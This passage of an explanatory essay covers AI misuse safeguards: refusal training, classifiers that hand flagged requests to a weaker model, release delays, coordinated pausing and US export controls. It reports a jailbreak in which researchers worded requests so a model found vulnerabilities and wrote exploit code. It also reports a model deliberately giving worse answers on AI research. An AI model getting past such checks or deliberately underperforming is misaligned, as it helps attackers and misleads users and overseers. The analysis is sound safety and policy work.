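Another AI model graded the answers in these tests, which is a reason for caution. OpenAI therefore also asked people to compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without showing them the company's rules. They rated 90% of the answers from the experimental model with the new training as safe, and 87% of those from the other model. They found the first model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other's in 30%, with the rest tied. In the controlled comparison, the new training mainly made answers more useful, without making them less safe.

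Some researchers would rather improve refusals than replace them. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model's refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives, without changing which requests the model refuses.

Both approaches require somebody to decide how much detail is too much. OpenAI asks whether an answer would make harm materially easier, so its models may give a broad overview of how car thieves work but not instructions. Both approaches also depend on the developer running the model itself. If the developer publishes the weights, others can remove this kind of training with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

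### Claude Fable 5's classifiers

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it relied mainly on classifiers that looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by distillation. When a classifier detected one, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user was notified. *Behold Mythos!* adds that Fable 5 also gave deliberately worse answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI.

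Switching to a weaker model makes a false alarm much less annoying. Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's best public model until that day, so a student whose innocent question about cells triggered the switch still got a good answer. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch. In those sessions, Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.

That figure is an average over all customers, most of whom never ask about viruses or malware. It hardly reflects biologists' experience, since Fable 5 handed off most questions about biology. Security staff had similar trouble. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, found that Opus 4.8 took over routine defensive tasks such as investigating a break-in, according to a news report reposted on longform.social.

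Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block dangerous requests, ambiguous ones, and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. With a wide margin, a user who gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches something harmless. People will still get around some of these safeguards. More than 1,000 hours of outside testing found no general way to do so, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial.

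Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It widened the restriction partly because of a test involving a virus used to deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not trained its models for the task. This also suggests that filtering specialised models is less effective, because a general model may be able to do the same work.

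### Why false alarms outnumber real ones

When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier mostly stops harmless ones. Suppose that a company receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It stops 990 harmful requests and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 11 flagged requests is harmful.

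This table compares that classifier with three others on the same million requests. All the rates are invented.

| Classifier | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flagged requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99.9%, wrongly flags 5% | 1 | 49,950 | 2% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 10 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.15% | 10 | About 1,500 | 40% |
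| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 100 | 999 | 47% |

A company can usually move between the first row and the last by making the same classifier more or less strict. Moving from the second row to the third requires a better classifier, which takes time to build.

Going from the second row to the first stops nine more harmful requests and interrupts 39,960 more harmless ones. That is worthwhile only if a harmful request does more than 4,440 times as much damage, on average, as a needless interruption. A request that helped somebody start a pandemic would easily do that much damage, but a request for help with a minor break-in might not. Passing flagged requests to a good second model reduces the damage from each interruption, so a company can justify using a classifier that flags more requests. Closing the account of everyone who triggers the classifier would be much harder to justify.

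### Releasing early with a broad classifier

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the model for everybody by weeks or months, whereas releasing it with a broad classifier let people in other fields use it at once. Biologists were no worse off than if the company had waited, and they could use Fable 5 for everything except biology.

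The improved biology classifier arrived on 7 August, 59 days after the launch. If Anthropic had waited for this update, customers would have missed about 40 days of access to Fable 5, not counting the weeks in June when nobody could use the model. The gain from launching early may have been larger, because the company planned to find false alarms using records of real requests, which it would not have had without a launch.

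The reasoning holds only if the broad classifier stops nearly all dangerous requests. It also suits a company that wants to start selling the model. But withholding the whole model to protect the public from a few restricted subjects would also have denied people its help with all the others.

The first change to the classifiers after launch made them stricter. After a reported bypass led the US government to intervene in June, Anthropic trained a new cybersecurity classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also interrupted more harmless requests during routine programming.

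In August Anthropic relaxed the restrictions on biology. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier allows, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology questions then triggered about 85% fewer switches to the weaker model. Fable 5 could now explain a blood test, teach a biology lesson or help a doctor with clinical work.

Virology, toxicology and the design of molecules stayed restricted, so Fable 5 was still no use for developing drugs. These fields are hard to divide into safe and dangerous parts. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic has a separate programme for approved researchers who need help in these fields.

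Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that Fable 5.1, released in September, cut cybersecurity interruptions by roughly 60% per session for some users. According to Digital Pakistan, the model still restricted exploit building and penetration testing, in which a security team attacks its own systems to find weaknesses. Customers had been pressing for the change, and one company founder told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

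These percentages measure interruptions, not whether more harmful requests now get through. Anthropic says it checked that the new biology classifier still generally catches harmful and ambiguous research questions. But a company under pressure from customers has a reason to loosen its safeguards a little too far, so outside testers would have to count the harmful requests that get through as carefully as the company counts complaints.

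By August, Anthropic had also changed the fallback model for restricted questions from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5. The restriction withholds only the difference in capability between Fable 5 and the fallback model, so each time Anthropic improves the fallback, everyone gets better answers to restricted questions. The arrangement is safe only while the fallback model is too weak to give dangerous help.

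Developers cannot rely on classifiers and fallbacks after publishing a model's weights. These are separate programs on the developer's computers, so people who download the model can run it without them.

### Tools and defaults for a beneficial task

Users can type any request into a chat window, so the developer has to recognise the bad ones, but a tool built for one task allows far fewer requests. One example is Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, which uses Mythos 5. In August Anthropic said the model would soon be available in its partners' defensive tools as well.

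*Protein Set Transformer* notes that the public web server for AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins, does not allow predictions for certain viral proteins. The operator can check a submitted protein against a list, which is much easier than guessing what a user means by a question in English. But the check covers only people who use that server, and it may block researchers with unusual but legitimate projects.

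Defaults matter because most people never change them. In an article, the Computing Community Consortium gives the example of a product that collects no personal information unless the user agrees. This leaves less to steal if someone breaks into the central database, even in a way nobody foresaw. The Consortium concedes that such a default may conflict with the wishes of colleagues who want to make money from the data.

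O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering hazardous facts out of a model's training data, then connecting the model to a library of restricted material only when it is working for a trusted user. This is possible because a filtered model can still use hazardous facts when somebody supplies them. That is a weakness once the weights are public, but it could be an advantage when the model runs on the developer's own computers. The developer would still have to vet trusted users, but it would not have to guess the purpose of everyone else's questions about viruses, because the model would lack the dangerous information by default.

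## Can emphasising benefits reduce harm?

Some people hope to make a whole technology safer, much as a company can design a single product to favour good uses. They want developers and governments to publicise, fund and widely share the technology's benefits, and they expect this to reduce harm.

The hope that emphasising benefits will reduce harm is easily confused with the claim that the benefits outweigh the harms. Suppose an AI model saves businesses £100 million a year and helps criminals steal £10 million. If the savings double, the benefits outweigh the harm by even more, but the criminals still steal £10 million. Promoting the benefits reduces harm only if criminals then try less often, succeed less often or take less.

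A simple formula keeps these effects apart:

*H = N × p × L*

Here *H* is the expected harm, *N* the number of attempts, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *L* the average loss from a successful attempt. With 200 attempts a year, a 5% chance of success and an average loss of £1 million per success, the expected harm is £10 million a year. Promoting benefits could lower it in four ways.

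| Mechanism | What it might lower | How it might backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Attention: fewer people think about destructive uses | *N* | Defenders think about them less too |
| Defence: possible victims use the technology to protect themselves | *p* and *L* | Attackers use it as well |
| Direction: money and talent go into protective work | *p* and *L*, usually after years | The work turns out to help attackers |
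| Bargain: people get the benefits in return for restraint | *N* | They learn skills that raise *p* |

Because the three quantities multiply, lowering one does not reduce harm if another rises enough to offset it. If wider access to a model raises the number of attempts from 200 to 300, the chance of success must fall from 5% to below 3.3% for harm to decrease.

### Attention

Warning about a weapon can give someone the idea of using it. In late 2001 the journalist Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul that had reportedly come from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. They held a message to Atif from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, dated 15 April 1999. Al-Zawahiri, who had been reading a book about biological weapons, wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" about how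 easy they were to make. The following month the two men started a chemical and biological weapons programme with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* suggests that al-Zawahiri may have had in mind a warning from the US defence secretary, William Cohen. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population.

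Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, calls this kind of danger an "attention hazard", meaning that drawing attention to an especially potent idea increases risk even if the idea is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, so an attacker has to search for an effective one, and a government that discusses its worst weaknesses shortens the search. Bostrom adds that a vivid presentation can have effects that a dry account of the same facts would not, and Cohen's use of a bag of sugar made his warning very vivid.

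The memo is good evidence because al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to exaggerate his enemies' influence. But al-Qaeda already wanted weapons of mass destruction, so the memo explains only why it turned to biology. Bin Laden had called acquiring such weapons a religious duty in 1998, and Harmouch (2026) traces the group's programmes to a longstanding ambition. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* describes a manuscript, attributed to a member of al-Qaeda's ruling council, which says the group hoped the weapons would deter the United States. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, thought the interest began with the nerve gas attack in Tokyo in 1995.

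Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme also failed. Its first recruit, a Pakistani microbiologist, could not get a disease-causing strain and complained about the lack of money. His replacement had only a bachelor's degree, and the group abandoned its laboratory in Kandahar after the American-led invasion in October 2001. The warnings may have raised *N*, but *p* stayed close to zero.

Other terrorists have done little better with such weapons, as Peter Bergen recounts in CTC Sentinel (2026). Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, but the CIA officer who led operations against the bombers said the blasts killed people, not the gas. The Islamic State, which at one point controlled more people than live in New York City, produced only weak mustard gas. In 2016 a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people in a nightclub in Orlando. The anthrax letters of 2001,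 which the FBI concluded came from a leading American expert on biological weapons, killed about a tenth as many. A group that turns to biology because of a warning may therefore do less damage than it would have with guns.

That is reassuring only while the weapons stay hard to make. Bergen thinks AI and synthetic biology may make them easier to produce. He cites a July 2026 test by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, in which 15 of 27 AI models gave information on such weapons beyond what was publicly available. If *p* rises, each additional attempt that a warning inspires becomes more dangerous.

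Even so, keeping quiet about destructive uses is a weak remedy. An attacker who notices that an enemy is trying to suppress an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Publicity about benefits can also reveal the same idea. In August 2026 scientists at Stanford University announced that they had made 16 new viruses designed by their AI program. Such viruses could treat disease by killing bacteria, but the announcement also revealed to everyone that AI can design working viruses. Silence about hacking would achieve even less, because criminals already know that breaking into computers is profitable.

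### Defence

Attackers' targets may become harder to attack if they use a technology widely. The best evidence for this is the history of automated tools for finding software flaws. In 1990 researchers at the University of Wisconsin reported that random characters had crashed or frozen at least a quarter of the standard Unix programs they tested. Their method grew into the fuzzers that security teams use today. A second kind of tool, the symbolic execution engine, works out mathematically which inputs would send a program down each of its possible paths.

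Anybody could download these tools, including criminals. Kapoor and Narayanan note in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that defenders still gained more, partly because organisations interested in defence paid for much of the work. Since 2016, for example, Google has run fuzzers continuously on important open-source projects and reported the results privately to their maintainers. Google says this had helped them fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities by May 2025.

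Developers also have the advantage that a repair protects everyone who installs it. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a public tool can find 80 of them. If the developer runs the tool first and fixes all 80, an attacker with the same tool finds nothing. If the developer fixes only 10, the attacker finds 70. Giving both sides the same tool can therefore favour the defenders, but only if they repair most of the flaws it finds.

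AI models have made repairs faster for some companies. In spring 2026 Anthropic released a test version of Claude Security, a code-scanning product that ran on the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 rather than the restricted Mythos Preview. In its first three weeks, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By the same date, open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic says this is largely because Claude Security's customers fix their own code, while flaws in open-source software usually have to be disclosed privately to a volunteer.

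The result suggests that a beneficial product can strengthen defences without anyone needing early access to a restricted model. It does not prove that *p* fell. Anthropic, which sells the product, did not report how serious the flaws were, how many would have been fixed anyway, or whether customers suffered fewer break-ins.

Wide use can also help defend against attacks that do not depend on a software flaw. In one case, criminals took over a bank customer's email account and made fake phone calls to arrange a $1.5 million transfer. The bank, a partner in Project Glasswing, used Mythos Preview to help detect the fraud and stop the payment.

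These gains go to organisations with the staff to use the tools. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among those that remain poorly defended. They want governments to pay for AI-assisted testing of such systems and to reward outsiders who find flaws. Without that help, promoting AI's benefits may do little for these organisations while making their attackers more capable.

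### Direction

Another hope is that attractive uses of a technology will draw money and talent away from dangerous ones. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed something like this in 2023, which he called "defensive acceleration". He wanted people to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as better ventilation against airborne disease and software that a computer can prove correct. The proposal is mostly about the accelerating half of differential technology development. Unlike a call for delay, which mainly involves stopping work, it also gives people who enjoy building things something to build.

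Sandberg offers some support for this approach. Academic researchers readily follow funding, perhaps too readily, and new funding meets less resistance than a cut. His main peaceful example is solar power. Governments and companies kept investing in it while it was still too expensive to compete, and the price of a solar panel fell by about 20% each time the total number shipped doubled. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by almost 90%. Solar power can now replace fossil fuels in many places without a ban.

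Protective projects also need less agreement than bans. A ban can fail if one country or company ignores it, but a vaccine project can go ahead with a single funder. If 20 funders each have an independent 10% chance of backing a project, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Unfortunately, somebody is likely to fund a dangerous project for the same reason.

Sandberg expects a protective technology to work best when it acts directly on the problem, when people can agree on whether it has worked, and when researchers are improving something that already exists. New encryption that quantum computers can't break meets these conditions fairly well. Experts expect powerful quantum computers to break nearly all the encryption in use today, so the NSA, Google and others are trying to replace it before those computers arrive.

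It is often much harder to tell which work is protective. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar, and military censors let him publish because they saw no use for the work. American engineers then used it to design stealth aircraft. Nielsen points out that even a vaccine can have an offensive use, since an army immune to a disease could spread it among people who are not.

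Most of the evidence that research can be redirected is also about funding. A company that demonstrates a medical use of its model may inspire some researchers, but a prize, grant or guaranteed customer gives them a much stronger reason to change what they work on. Solar power took decades to become cheap, so defensive acceleration is unlikely to achieve much during a delay of a few months unless the work is already under way.

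### Atoms for Peace

Governments have also offered a technology's benefits in exchange for a promise not to use it destructively. The best-known attempt began with *Atoms for Peace*, US President Eisenhower's (1953) speech to the United Nations. According to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Age Timeline* (1993), he suggested that countries with nuclear material give some of it to a new international agency, which would share it for peaceful uses such as farming and medicine. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made the bargain explicit. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the treaty affirmed their right to peaceful nuclear technology.

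The bargain was meant to lower *N*, the number of countries trying to build a bomb. But it also spread knowledge and equipment that could raise *p*, their chance of succeeding.

India's nuclear test in 1974 showed that danger. Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986) describes how India extracted plutonium for the device from the spent fuel of a reactor that Canada had supplied. The United States had provided the heavy water that the reactor needed to run. India had promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, so it called the bomb a "peaceful nuclear device".

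It is harder to say whether India would have built a bomb without this help. Weiss's *India and the NPT* reports that Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru asked the physicist Homi Bhabha how long a bomb would take. Bhabha said about a year, and Nehru told him to wait for an order. India's leaders evidently wanted the option of a bomb, and foreign help may have made building one cheaper and quicker.

To test whether civilian nuclear help usually spreads weapons, Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete a bomb, especially if they faced military threats. This held even for help that looked harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor.

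In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) reached a different conclusion by looking only at reactors that generate electricity. For each country in each year from 1954 to 2000, he recorded whether it started a weapons programme. The last column below is calculated from the other two and rounded.

| Country's situation | Country-years | Chance of starting a weapons programme in a year | Programmes started |
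|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% | 14 |
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% | 1 |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% | 11 |
| One operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | 4 |

Countries with a working power reactor were slightly less likely to seek a bomb. Countries with a reactor either working or under construction were more than twice as likely to seek one as countries with neither. But countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised, which makes a weapons programme easier. After Miller adjusted for this, their odds of starting a programme in a given year were only 40% higher, and the difference was not statistically significant. Industrial capacity raised the odds about sevenfold.

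As the last column shows, only 15 programmes began in the whole period, and only one of them in a country whose power reactor was already running. Miller acknowledges that a real effect is hard to detect when events are this rare. His results are therefore evidence against a large effect of power reactors but cannot rule out a moderate one. He also found that, among countries that had already decided to seek a bomb, four of the nine with an energy programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight without one.

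Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right because they measured different things. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. His measure also includes research reactors and training, and the plutonium for India's 1974 test came from a research reactor. This help leaves a country with skills and materials that it can keep using even if the supplier later objects.

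A nuclear power programme keeps a country dependent on its suppliers. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Suppliers could threaten to stop deliveries if a country sought weapons. The reactors were also easy to watch, and they gave inspectors and spies a reason to look closely. Israel, North Korea and Iraq all pursued weapons without civilian power programmes, and American intelligence was slow to recognise how far each had got.

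Governments had to build these restraints, and did much of that work after India's test. *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978* (Sarkar, 2019) describes how the United States tried to stop West European countries from exporting sensitive nuclear technology in the following years. From 1978, the United States exported only to countries that allowed inspections of all their nuclear facilities, and the other main suppliers adopted the same rule in 1992. Suppliers had often had other priorities. According to the Rising Powers Initiative, Fuhrmann's later book argues that governments gave nuclear help to strengthen alliances, weaken rivals and secure oil.

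Miller calls the old fear that nuclear energy would spread weapons a partly "self-defeating prophecy", because it led policymakers to put the restraints in place. If he is right, Atoms for Peace is weak evidence that emphasising benefits alone reduces harm. Suppliers could withhold the benefits, but it took people worried about the danger to threaten this and to insist on inspections.

Access to an AI model on its developer's computers resembles imported fuel, since the developer can monitor its use and cut off customers who break the rules. Publishing the model's weights is more like training a country's scientists, because the supplier cannot take back what it has given. Such bargains also require a partner who wants a lasting relationship. A government may give up a weapon to keep its power stations running, but a criminal who needs a model only briefly loses little when the developer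 closes the account.

### When attackers benefit too

Improving a technology for a beneficial use often makes it better suited to harmful ones too. In 2022 the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals investigated whether a model it used to design safe drugs could also design poisons. According to CTC Sentinel, a scientist simply rewarded the model for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. Within hours it had proposed thousands of potentially lethal compounds. Nobody had shown that they could be made or would be stable, so the list was far from a weapon. Still, years of work on a beneficial use had given the company most of what it needed for the harmful one.

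Anthropic expects models like Mythos Preview to eventually make software much safer, because developers will catch flaws before releasing a program. But attackers may benefit first, because the models find flaws quickly and users install patches slowly. Anthropic therefore recommends measures that do not depend on any single patch arriving in time, such as requiring more than a password to log in and keeping detailed records of network activity.

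### When a hopeful message hides a danger

People seldom prepare for a danger they have not heard of. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA repeatedly warned the White House that al-Qaeda was planning something large, but senior officials were more worried about hostile states such as Iraq. Bergen quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1962 of a tendency to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". The officials would not have been better prepared if they had talked less about danger.

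Exaggerated warnings can be disastrous as well. After the attacks, the same officials became convinced that terrorists might get weapons of mass destruction from Iraq, which had none. The resulting war, which began in 2003, and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and more than 4,400 American service members. That is vastly more than the handful of people whom terrorists have killed with such weapons.

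An accurate warning can lead people to adopt a beneficial use. Anthropic reports that Project Glasswing prompted many organisations outside the programme to start searching their own code with public models, after the company had publicised how good AI was becoming at hacking. A campaign that praised AI's usefulness to programmers without mentioning exploits would have given them less reason to hurry.

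A warning therefore has to help defenders more than it helps attackers. That is fairly easy in computer security, where a company can announce a serious flaw and tell users to install the patch without explaining how to exploit it. It is harder in biology because the people who screen DNA orders need to know exactly which sequences to look for, though they can share that list privately. A government can still stockpile masks and improve ventilation without naming a pathogen, and Cohen could have asked Congress for vaccines without telling a television audience how many people a bag of anthrax would kill.

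### Which harms the argument covers

Emphasising benefits is most likely to reduce frequent, limited crimes against organisations that can use the technology themselves, such as fraud against banks and break-ins at large software companies. These organisations have money and staff for defence, and they can absorb the loss from each failed defence and learn from it. If wide use of AI makes most attacks fail, total harm can fall even though some attacks still succeed.

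The argument may also apply to governments that depend on a supplier and value what it provides. It does not apply to a state that has its own equally good model or a small hospital that never installs the patches.

Accidents are a separate problem, because *N* includes only deliberate attempts. If more laboratories do useful work on viruses, there are more places where a virus could escape. Promoting the benefits of that work therefore makes accidents more likely unless the laboratories also become safer.

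The argument is weakest for catastrophes. Suppose 100 people try to start a pandemic, and each has an independent 1% chance of success. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If better defences halve each person's chance, it is still 39%. A bank might be pleased to halve its losses from fraud, but nobody could accept a 39% chance of a pandemic. When a single success would be catastrophic, developers and governments also have to keep the number of capable attackers very small, and promoting good uses of the same capability does not do that.

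## Who decides on a delay, and what makes it last?

Keeping a dangerous capability away from most attackers requires every company that can supply it to hold it back. Anthropic decided alone to hold back Mythos Preview, but once OpenAI had a comparable model, either company could have ended the delay.

### The cost of waiting alone

Suppose companies A and B each have a new model that could help attackers. Each can release it now or wait six months. The table gives A's profit over those months, then B's, in invented units.

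| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 50, 50 | 20, 70 |
| **A releases** | 70, 20 | 40, 40 |

If only one of two competing companies releases the capability, it takes customers from the other. If both release it, neither gains customers, and both face the lawsuits and stricter rules that follow misuse.

Suppose two companies, A and B, must each decide whether to release a model or wait. If B waits, A earns 70 by releasing and 50 by waiting. If B releases, A earns 40 by releasing and 20 by waiting. Releasing earns A 20 more in either case, and the same is true for B. So both release and earn 40 each, though each would have earned 50 if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The public does badly too. Attackers need only one of the two models, so a company that waits alone loses money and protects hardly anyone.

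A summary published by Fudan University makes the same point about pausing research. A laboratory that stops alone falls behind without achieving its safety aims, so a pause should cover laboratories in several countries and include checks that they have all stopped.

Companies sometimes delay a release on their own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in the meantime and became far better known. Anthropic survived the setback and completed the largest initial public offering on record in November 2026.

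In the example, waiting would be the better choice if releasing early carried a penalty of more than 20 or waiting earned a reward of more than 20. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks such rewards exist. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own strategy, and he accepts that competition also pushes companies the other way.

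Companies also face each other again with every new model. Suppose that each waits as long as the other does, but never waits again once the other has released early. Breaking ranks then earns a company 20 extra now and costs it 10 in every later round. If each round matters *δ* times as much as the one before, the later losses add up to

*10δ / (1 − δ)*

This exceeds 20 when *δ* is above two-thirds, so two patient companies could keep waiting without anyone forcing them to. The arrangement breaks down if they cannot monitor each other, or if one thinks the next model will decide the contest, because later rounds then hardly matter to it. It also breaks down when a third company releases a comparable model, as Z.ai did in August.

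Sometimes a company needs only a believable promise that the other will wait. If fear of blame for a disaster cut the profit of releasing alone from 70 to 45, A would prefer to wait as long as it expected B to wait.

### How far a company's own promise binds it

A company can promise in advance to hold back any model that crosses a stated threshold, as OpenAI did before Astra. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a group of staff recommends what to do, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a board committee can reverse the decision. This means the person who can accept the risk is also responsible for the company's sales.

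The 2025 framework also let OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's 2024 policy contained a similar exception. These exceptions are sensible because a company that waits alone protects few people, but they mean that one careless competitor can give the others grounds to relax their commitments.

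Some American states have begun to give these promises legal force. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, which is small compared with the revenue from a leading model. Developers can also change their promises easily, because the law lets them rewrite the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

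Such a law would not have prolonged the restriction on Mythos Preview, because Anthropic imposed that restriction outside its written policy.

In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups objected that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted the government to set binding standards and require independent audits.

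### Agreements between companies

On 12 September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom. The four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 29 September they signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Two months later there was no real enforcement, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), although the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

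*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes a more detailed plan, in which companies test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a test, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers are told so that they can pause work on similar models. The developer then investigates the capability and adds safeguards. Work resumes only once the models meet a safety threshold.

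Besides delaying a release, companies would stop training the models, stop publishing related research and restrict access to similar models already on sale. They could not restrict access to a model whose weights they had published, so members would have to keep the weights of their most advanced models private.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions.

| Version | Why a company pauses | Who checks | Who decides when to resume | Main weakness |
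|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Whistleblowers and the public | Each company | One company that refuses could cause severe harm |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between the companies | The other companies | The companies together | A company can pay the penalty and carry on |
| Mutual auditor | A contract with one shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Companies may not trust one body with so much power |
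| Required pausing | The law | A regulator | The regulator | Legislators have to act first |

They consider voluntary pausing the easiest to arrange but the least desirable, and find the mutual auditor especially promising. This auditor would apply the same tests to every company, and each company would know that its rivals had to stop too. Pausing could still cost a company millions or even billions of dollars, so it would need to trust the auditor's judgement. If each company chose its own auditor instead, a company that was behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

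In 2023, ARC Evals, now called METR, was the only organisation Alaga and Schuett thought could do the auditor's job. In 2026 Anthropic let METR review internal data and interview staff. That experience is useful, but an auditor would need far more authority to keep a company's product off the market.

Competition law is a serious obstacle to any such agreement. It generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell, because customers then pay more or go without. Alaga and Schuett leave the legal analysis to specialists, but suggest that each company could sign a separate agreement with a third party, such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Governments could also grant a limited exemption, as they have in other industries.

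Companies that agree to a delay through separate contracts may still violate antitrust law. In 2013 an American court found that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among five book publishers, although each had its own contract with Apple. Safety is a better reason for an agreement than higher book prices, but companies would want an exemption or a law before relying on it.

### Early warning and shared access

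Companies can share warnings without agreeing to stop selling anything. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes adapting the system that security researchers use for software flaws. A developer or outside researcher who discovers a dangerous capability in a model would report it to a coordinator in the government. Before the public hears of the capability, the coordinator would pass important reports to the agencies and companies that can prepare defences.

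In one imagined case, a developer finds before release that its model is good at attacking computer systems, and the government works with developers to use the model to protect critical infrastructure. In another, improvements to a freely available biological design tool make it better at designing pathogens. Nobody can withdraw the tool, but governments can follow its progress and build countermeasures.

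The proposal depends on people reporting bad news to the government, and they have several reasons not to. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues also found that no agency was clearly responsible for some of the risks, such as models that deceive people. They want Congress to appoint the coordinator, strengthen the reporting requirements and pay for more government testing.

Early warning makes a delay more useful but does little to make it longer, because a company that reports a capability could still release the model the next day. Early warning may lengthen a delay indirectly, since a company that knows its rivals have found the same danger may be more confident that they will wait too.

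A forum post, *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard*, suggests that all the leading laboratories give the same group of organisations early access to new models. Each organisation would use the model to improve its security and publish a report on whether the model was safe to release. The reports would be advisory at first, but a release might later need the approval of a large majority of the group. The author expects early access to last two or three months, which would burden each company about equally.

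A commenter replied that this would give more power to already powerful organisations, and that skilled attackers are the most determined to pass any vetting. The author answered that a few dozen organisations are easier to monitor than the whole public, and that membership could rotate. The worry about power is stronger when every laboratory uses the same list. A security firm that Anthropic turned down in April could ask OpenAI, but under a shared list it would have no other laboratory to ask.

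### The June 2026 export controls

The US government's approach was voluntary at first. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before selected partners received them. Ten days later, the government used compulsion against Anthropic.

Amazon researchers found a way round the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. They worded their requests in a particular way to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report and concluded that foreign military or intelligence services might use the models.

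On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners inside the United States and its own foreign employees. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

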